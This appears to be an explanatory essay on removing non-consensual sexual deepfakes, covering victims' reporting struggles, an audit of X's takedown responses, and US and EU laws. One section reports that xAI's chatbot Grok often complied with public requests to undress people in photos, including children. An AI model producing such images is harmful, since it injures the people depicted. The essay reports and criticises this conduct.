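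### From finding an image to removing it

A victim has to find an image before she can report it. She may find it by searching for her own name, or hear about it from a friend or a stranger. Looking for more copies is risky because her searches and clicks can push the image higher in search results. If an abusive partner has put spyware on her phone, he may also see what she is doing.

Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 people in the United States about abuse involving intimate images. Their cases include real as well as faked images, but platforms often handle both through the same reporting channels. A thief had taken one participant's erotic photos, impersonated the participant on Instagram and solicited sex from their followers. The reporting form made the participant choose between impersonation, harassment and inappropriate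 content, so they searched online for the category most likely to get a response. Another participant had blocked and unblocked the man threatening her on Reddit, which prevented her from reporting him. A third no longer had copies of their stolen photos, so to file a report they had to take screenshots from the site that hosted them. They did this five times as reports failed or the photos reappeared.

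Delay matters because people copy an image while a platform considers the complaint. One woman's picture stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, and by then users had copied it to other sites, each with its own removal procedure. For the participants whose cases had ended, the process took from a few hours to two or three years. The three quickest cases all involved people who were minors at the time, possibly because the law on sexual images of children is stricter, though two other minors waited months.

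Platforms responded faster to lawyers, but only a few of the 13 participants had one. Even with a lawyer, one participant needed almost seven weeks and lawsuits in more than one state to learn from Instagram who had been sending her photos to people she knew. Someone who can't identify the sender can sue only the platform, and American law has largely protected platforms from liability for what their users post. The police are often little help either. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 30% of adults who had reported such abuse to the police found reporting useful.

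Victims may have no legal recourse even when they know who made the fakes. YAC News reports that Molly Kelley, a Minnesota law student, learned that a family friend had made sexual fakes of her and about 80 other women. As far as she knew, he had broken no law. The article also reports that Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl, spent eight and a half months trying to get faked images of herself off Snapchat.

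Removal often doesn't last. StopNCII lets victims submit digital fingerprints of their images so that participating platforms can block copies. But an edited copy can get past the filter, and a perpetrator can generate a new image from the same photo in minutes. A site can also remain in search results after it is shut down. Shultz and colleagues found that Google searches for the names of ten members of the European Parliament still returned results from CFAKE almost four months after authorities had seized the site.

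Closing a whole site may move its users elsewhere. In May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the American removal law, MrDeepfakes shut down because a service provider cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked three other sites until the end of September. They used posting in other pornographic categories to estimate how many sexual fakes users would have shared without the vote and the shutdown. Actual posting stayed at or above that estimate on all three sites. On one of them, the increase had begun beforehand, so the shutdown can't explain all of it. The study also ended before platforms had to comply with the law's removal rules, so it provides little evidence about how enforcement has worked since.

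### Which complaints did X act on?

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the legal basis of a complaint affects how a platform responds. They generated nude pictures of five women who did not exist and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted ten copies of each picture on X, 50 posts in all, from ten new accounts. Posing as the women depicted, they reported 25 posts as copyright infringement and 25 as non-consensual nudity.

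| | Copyright complaint | Nudity complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | none removed |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5 (temporarily) | 0 of 5 |

X's own rules banned the images in both groups. The obvious difference is that a federal law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, requires platforms to act promptly on valid copyright notices, while in 2024 no such law covered nudity complaints. The lead author, Qiwei Li, told Hindi that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies" (*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, 2026).

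The experiment supports that reading, but the comparison was imperfect. The copyright reports contained more detail because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a short version. X also allows consensual adult material, and the posts carried hashtags such as "#porn", so a moderator could not easily tell that the women objected, which a moderator does not have to determine for a copyright claim. The posts averaged only about eight views each, and X might treat a widely shared image differently.

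Copyright is a poor substitute for a right to removal. It normally belongs to whoever took the photo, so a woman can use it for a selfie but not for a picture that a friend or a stranger took. Her complaint must also include her full name and street address, and X passes it on to the person who posted the image, so someone hiding from a stalker could hardly file one safely. In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues found that reporting one copy did not remove identical copies, even from the same account.

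Later checks have looked at reporting systems but have not repeated the removal test. Reporters for Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* examined 16 apps and platforms in the week before the American removal rules took effect on 19 May 2026. They found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all but one, Apple's App Store. Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on seven large platforms between February and May 2026 and found that most leave a reported image visible during review. X's policy still referred to images "taken" without consent, which poorly describes images generated by software. These checks show that victims now have more forms to fill in, but finding out how often the forms lead to removal would take another audit like the one in 2024.

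### When the platform's own tool makes the image

Removal rules generally assume that users make images and platforms merely host them. That assumption failed when X built image editing with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, into its main interface in late 2025. Users began publicly asking Grok to undress people in photos or put them in bikinis, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Cui and colleagues. The number of people in these images is unknown, and "sexualised" covers more than nudity.

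Nobody needed a detector to know where these pictures came from. The people in them had to complain to the company whose product had made the images. According to the technology blog Techdirt, Musk at first joined in by asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini, and later warned that people who used it to make illegal images would "suffer consequences". Police have since arrested several users over sexual images of children, in some cases after reports from X. People depicted in the images have sued xAI, and xAI sued a user in July 2026.

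Users who typed the requests share the blame, but xAI could have made Grok refuse them. Much of the material on 4chan can't be stopped this way. Cui and colleagues traced about two-thirds of the videos they collected to Wan, a model anyone can download and run at home, where no company can block a request or recall the software.

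## What remedies do they propose, and what have new laws done?

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have since acted on some of Paris and Donovan's proposals, mostly for sexual fakes. The two made their proposals in different places and did not always ask for the same things.

### What each of them asked for

In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, Paris and Donovan asked that vulnerable groups influence public media systems. They also wanted at-risk communities to share in the power of expertise, so that a few specialists would not decide alone what is true. Both demands are hard to write into a bill, because someone has to choose who speaks for a group and which decisions they take part in.

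Paris was more specific in *The deeper danger of deepfakes*, where she asked technology companies for stricter protocols for removing or labelling false and defamatory content. She also wanted the law to hold platforms accountable for spreading defamation. In the United States that would mean changing Section 230, the part of a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts.

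The forensics specialist Hany Farid has reached a similar view. In an interview with Scientific American, he said he doubted that filtering could restore trust in recordings, and he called for new liability rules and action against the businesses that make deception cheap and profitable. His agreement carries some weight because he has spent years studying the traces that fakes leave.

In her 2018 talk, Paris also argued for human moderators. She said that from the late 1960s to the early 2000s they brought social context to decisions about what people posted online, but that technology companies had since got rid of many of them and paid the rest poorly. She called valuing them more highly "a partial answer". She had little hope of legislation in the next few years, and Congress did not pass a law against sexual deepfakes until 2025. She suggested that journalists show companies how bad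 behavior would hurt their profits.

Donovan concentrated on how content spreads. In testimony to Congress in early January 2020, she compared platforms to radio towers, which amplify whatever they carry, and said this power gives them public interest obligations. She and the researcher danah boyd had argued that companies should handle amplification separately from content, and that distribution should be transparent and accountable. She also wanted regulatory limits on features that manipulators exploit, such as fake accounts, advertising tools that inflate engagement, and donation buttons. A rule about amplification could cover the clipped Biden video, since a company could stop recommending it without deciding whether to ban it.

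### Removal, labels and the Tumblr ban

Paris's requests to the platforms are in tension with her criticism of them. She told Schiffer that panic about deepfakes was being used to justify "quick technical solutions that don't address structural inequality", and she was particularly worried about AI-driven content filters. In her article, she wrote that labelling had proved insufficient against disinformation, but also asked companies to label and remove more of it.

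Paris's position on labels is consistent enough, because a measure can be insufficient alone and still worth having. Later experiments on warnings suggest that this is true of labels. Removal is harder to reconcile with her argument, because a company that removes more false content has to decide more often what is false, and she objects to leaving that decision to the powerful.

An exchange at the Philadelphia talk suggests how she might answer. Tumblr, a blogging site, was about to ban most pornography, and an audience member said the ban felt punitive to people who had used the site to explore their sexuality. Paris replied that the company was protecting its bottom line. By her account, Tumblr had decided it couldn't possibly talk to experts or the people affected, so it would "blanket cut it" because that was cheaper.

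On this view, companies should be judged by how they decide what to remove. A filter deletes every nude picture regardless of consent, and nobody has asked the people who will lose their pictures, whereas a trained moderator can act on a complaint from the woman in the picture. That would also explain why Paris wanted more rigorous removal and better-paid moderators. But she was answering off the cuff and had to ask the questioner what Tumblr had done, so her reply only hints at a considered position.

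The approach has practical limits because human review is expensive and a moderator often can't tell whether a damaging claim about a stranger is true. Consent to an intimate image is easier to establish because the person in the image knows whether she gave it, and the new American removal law relies on her word.

### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act works

Donald Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act* that one part of the law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or synthetic. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. Another part created the duties for platforms, which began a year later.

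The Act covers a synthetic image only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. Most generated nudes would now meet that standard. A crude face swap might not, even though it can humiliate someone just as badly. A film of a lookalike probably isn't covered either, because it records a real performance by somebody else.

The removal duties apply to websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content, including social media, messaging, video sharing and gaming services. According to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the person in the image or someone she authorises can file a removal request. It must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement of a good-faith belief that she did not consent. She doesn't need to own the copyright, and the Act does not require the platform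 to give her details to the person who posted the image. Both improve on the copyright complaints that victims had been using.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, though Orrick notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear. An edited copy is not identical, so the victim may have to report it separately. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces these duties. National Law Review reports that the FTC has advised companies to use digital fingerprints to stop removed images from reappearing. State laws with similar procedures remain in force.

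A platform that fails to comply with the Take It Down Act risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to dig.watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. Victims can complain to the FTC but cannot sue the platform under the Act, so whether a platform is penalized for ignoring them depends on which cases the FTC chooses to pursue.

Shortly before the duties began on 19 May 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including Apple, Meta, Reddit and X, to remind them of the deadline. The FTC (2026) then opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one. It also sent warning letters to a dozen websites and, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*, promised to enforce the law "vigorously". In September, the FTC's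 *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to complain if 48 hours had passed without a removal or a reply.

The letters show that the agency is paying attention, but they contain little information about how victims are faring. The 2024 audit of X gives some reason for optimism, since X promptly removed the images when a complaint invoked a law. The FTC's complaint file could eventually show which companies fail most often, although it won't include victims who give up or never hear of the website.

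### The stalled right to sue

The DEFIANCE Act, a bill before Congress, would lower some of the barriers to suing that Paris described. It would let a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it or held it intending to share it without her consent. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks where members of Congress stand, she could also sue anyone who requested and received the image. That would cover users who ask strangers to make fakes, as on the 4chan board.

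A successful plaintiff could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead seek her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. The court could make the defendant pay her legal fees. It could also let her use a pseudonym and seal the filings, so that suing did not publicise the image further. She would have ten years to sue from discovering the image or turning 18, whichever came later. Under the bill, labelling the image as fake would be no defence, which is appropriate because the harm does not depend on deception.

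The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, but the House has not voted on it. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill*, 2026). If the House does not act before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again.

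Even if it passes, the bill will help some victims much more than others. A woman whose former partner made the images knows whom to sue, and a lawyer may take her case in the hope of recovering fees. Someone attacked by an anonymous account must first identify its owner, and a teenager who made fakes of a classmate is unlikely to be able to pay $150,000. The bill mainly targets the people who make and spread the images, so it would not create the platform liability Paris wanted.

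The Deepfake Liability Act, a House bill from December 2025, comes closer to her proposal. According to the Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss' *Auchincloss, Maloy introduce bipartisan bill carving out bots & deepfakes* (2025), it would make Section 230 protection conditional on how a platform deals with abuse. Platforms would have to take basic steps against cyberstalking and abusive deepfakes, investigate credible complaints and remove content that violates people's privacy, according to a summary on Capitol Releases. AI-generated content would get no immunity. Paris's proposal is broader, because she wanted platforms to answer for defamation generally.

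### The European ban on nudification tools

The European Union has acted against the software as well as the images. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that removing content after the harm is done was "not nearly enough".

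The ban clearly covers an app sold for undressing people. A general image generator is harder to classify, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the test for it. A provider breaks the law if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical modification and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. The test could apply to a mainstream chatbot like Grok. Whether it applies to downloadable models is less certain, because users may be able to remove the safeguards, and regulators will have to decide how much work counts as significant modification.

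A business or other organisation using a general tool breaks the ban only if it intends to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so national criminal law will mostly have to cover cases like a man making fakes of a neighbour at home.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. Individuals can complain to them or go to court, which gives Europeans a route that the American removal law lacks. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky explains that for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower figure. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk at most €70,000, which its owner might treat as a cost of doing business. Blocking its customers' access could hurt it more. The Commission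 has already asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the first afternoon of the ban, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, a Green member of the European Parliament whom deepfake makers have targeted, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One afternoon is too short to judge the law, but the operators had known for months that it was coming. The only site that appeared to have gone was under Estonian law, which suggests that operators outside Europe will be harder to reach.

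### Which proposals have become law?

| Proposal | Closest measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter removal (Paris) | TAKE IT DOWN Act | False or defamatory recordings that are not intimate |
| Labelling (Paris) | EU rule on marking AI output | Cheap fakes, and any label a viewer can see |
| Platform liability for defamation (Paris) | Deepfake Liability Act, a bill | Defamation outside stalking and privacy cases |
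| Better-valued human moderators (Paris) | None | Pay and working conditions |
| Accountable amplification (Donovan) | EU Digital Services Act | American users |
| Influence for vulnerable groups (Paris and Donovan) | None | Any lasting role in decisions |

The marking rule, also in the AI Act, requires providers to mark synthetic output in a form that software can read. Since 2 December it has covered generators that were on the market before August. People scrolling through a feed still won't see the kind of label Paris had in mind unless the platform reads the mark and displays a notice.

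Donovan's proposal has fared better in Europe than in the United States. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess how their services, including recommendation systems, contribute to serious harms. In December, the European Commission used this law to ask app stores and Google Search whether they had assessed the risk of contributing to gender-based violence.

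Victims have influenced the new laws even without a formal role. Elliston Berry campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act after a fellow student made fakes of her and other girls at their Texas school, nine victims in all (Greeno, 2025, *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?*). Molly Kelley pressed for Minnesota's law against nudification tools. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), an American group that supports victims, has pursued legal, technical and social reform together since 2013. CCRI (2024) told a House subcommittee that it had helped raise the number of states with laws on intimate images from 3 to 48.

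This influence is real, but it falls short of what Paris and Donovan wanted. A campaigner can persuade legislators to pass a law and still have no say in how a platform writes its reporting form. The campaigners who are heard also tend to have a sympathetic story, a famous name or an organisation behind them. The Digital Services Act goes a little further by giving priority to complaints from approved expert groups, known as trusted flaggers. A victims' organisation can apply to become one.

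### Free speech and false complaints

When the 2019 report came out, David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Schiffer that any deepfake law "needs to account for free speech". He said people use altered video for parody, for political commentary, and to hide the identity of people who need protection. He added that prosecutors can already charge someone who uses a deepfake for blackmail or extortion.

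Two California laws faced this objection. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice ridiculed her candidacy. That September California passed one law that restricted the distribution of deceptive election content and required labels on parody, and another that ordered large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Kohls sued, arguing among other things that the required label would have filled his screen. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down both laws, holding that the restriction on distribution violated the First Amendment and that the order to platforms conflicted with Section 230.

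The order to platforms was close to what Paris had asked for, at least for elections. Congress could remove the Section 230 obstacle by amending the statute, but the First Amendment would still apply. Supporters of such laws can fairly reply that the usual alternative, answering false speech with more speech, often fails to undo all the damage. Greene's objection is still strong here, because many election deepfakes are not meant to deceive, and a law that lets officials suppress political videos could do more harm than the videos themselves.

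His argument is much weaker for sexual deepfakes. Existing law gave Kelley no remedy that she knew of, and parody rarely requires a realistic nude of a private person. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images, largely on privacy grounds, although judges may not extend all of that reasoning to fakes. In *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, Fight for the Future, a group opposed to online censorship, backs the bill because its narrow, specific wording protects other speech.

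Bans on tools are harder to draft narrowly than bans on publishing particular images. In July 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block Minnesota's nudification law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns nudification apps and Grok's part in the abuse, but he thinks the law is far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

Even a carefully worded removal law carries a risk of false complaints. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform may owe $53,088 if it wrongly keeps an image up, but it is protected from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. With 48 hours to decide, a cautious company will remove almost anything reported. Those likely to be harmed include adults who post their own sexual images and the people who were upset about Tumblr's ban. Powerful people can also file complaints. Trump told Congress in March 2025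 that he would use the law himself, claiming that nobody was treated worse online.

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which supports victims, shares the concern. In 2025 it welcomed the criminal part of the Act but warned that people could easily misuse the removal part.

Defenders of the deadline can reply that leaving up an intimate image does more damage than wrongly removing a legitimate one. A platform can restore a picture it wrongly removed, but it can't recall copies of an intimate image that spread while it was deciding. In the 2024 audit of X, too little removal was the more obvious problem. This is a good argument for acting fast, but not for denying the person who posted an image any right to contest its removal, as the Act does. American copyright law already has a procedure for contesting removals, and it makes people who knowingly file false notices liable for damages. Congress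 could add both safeguards without extending the 48-hour deadline.
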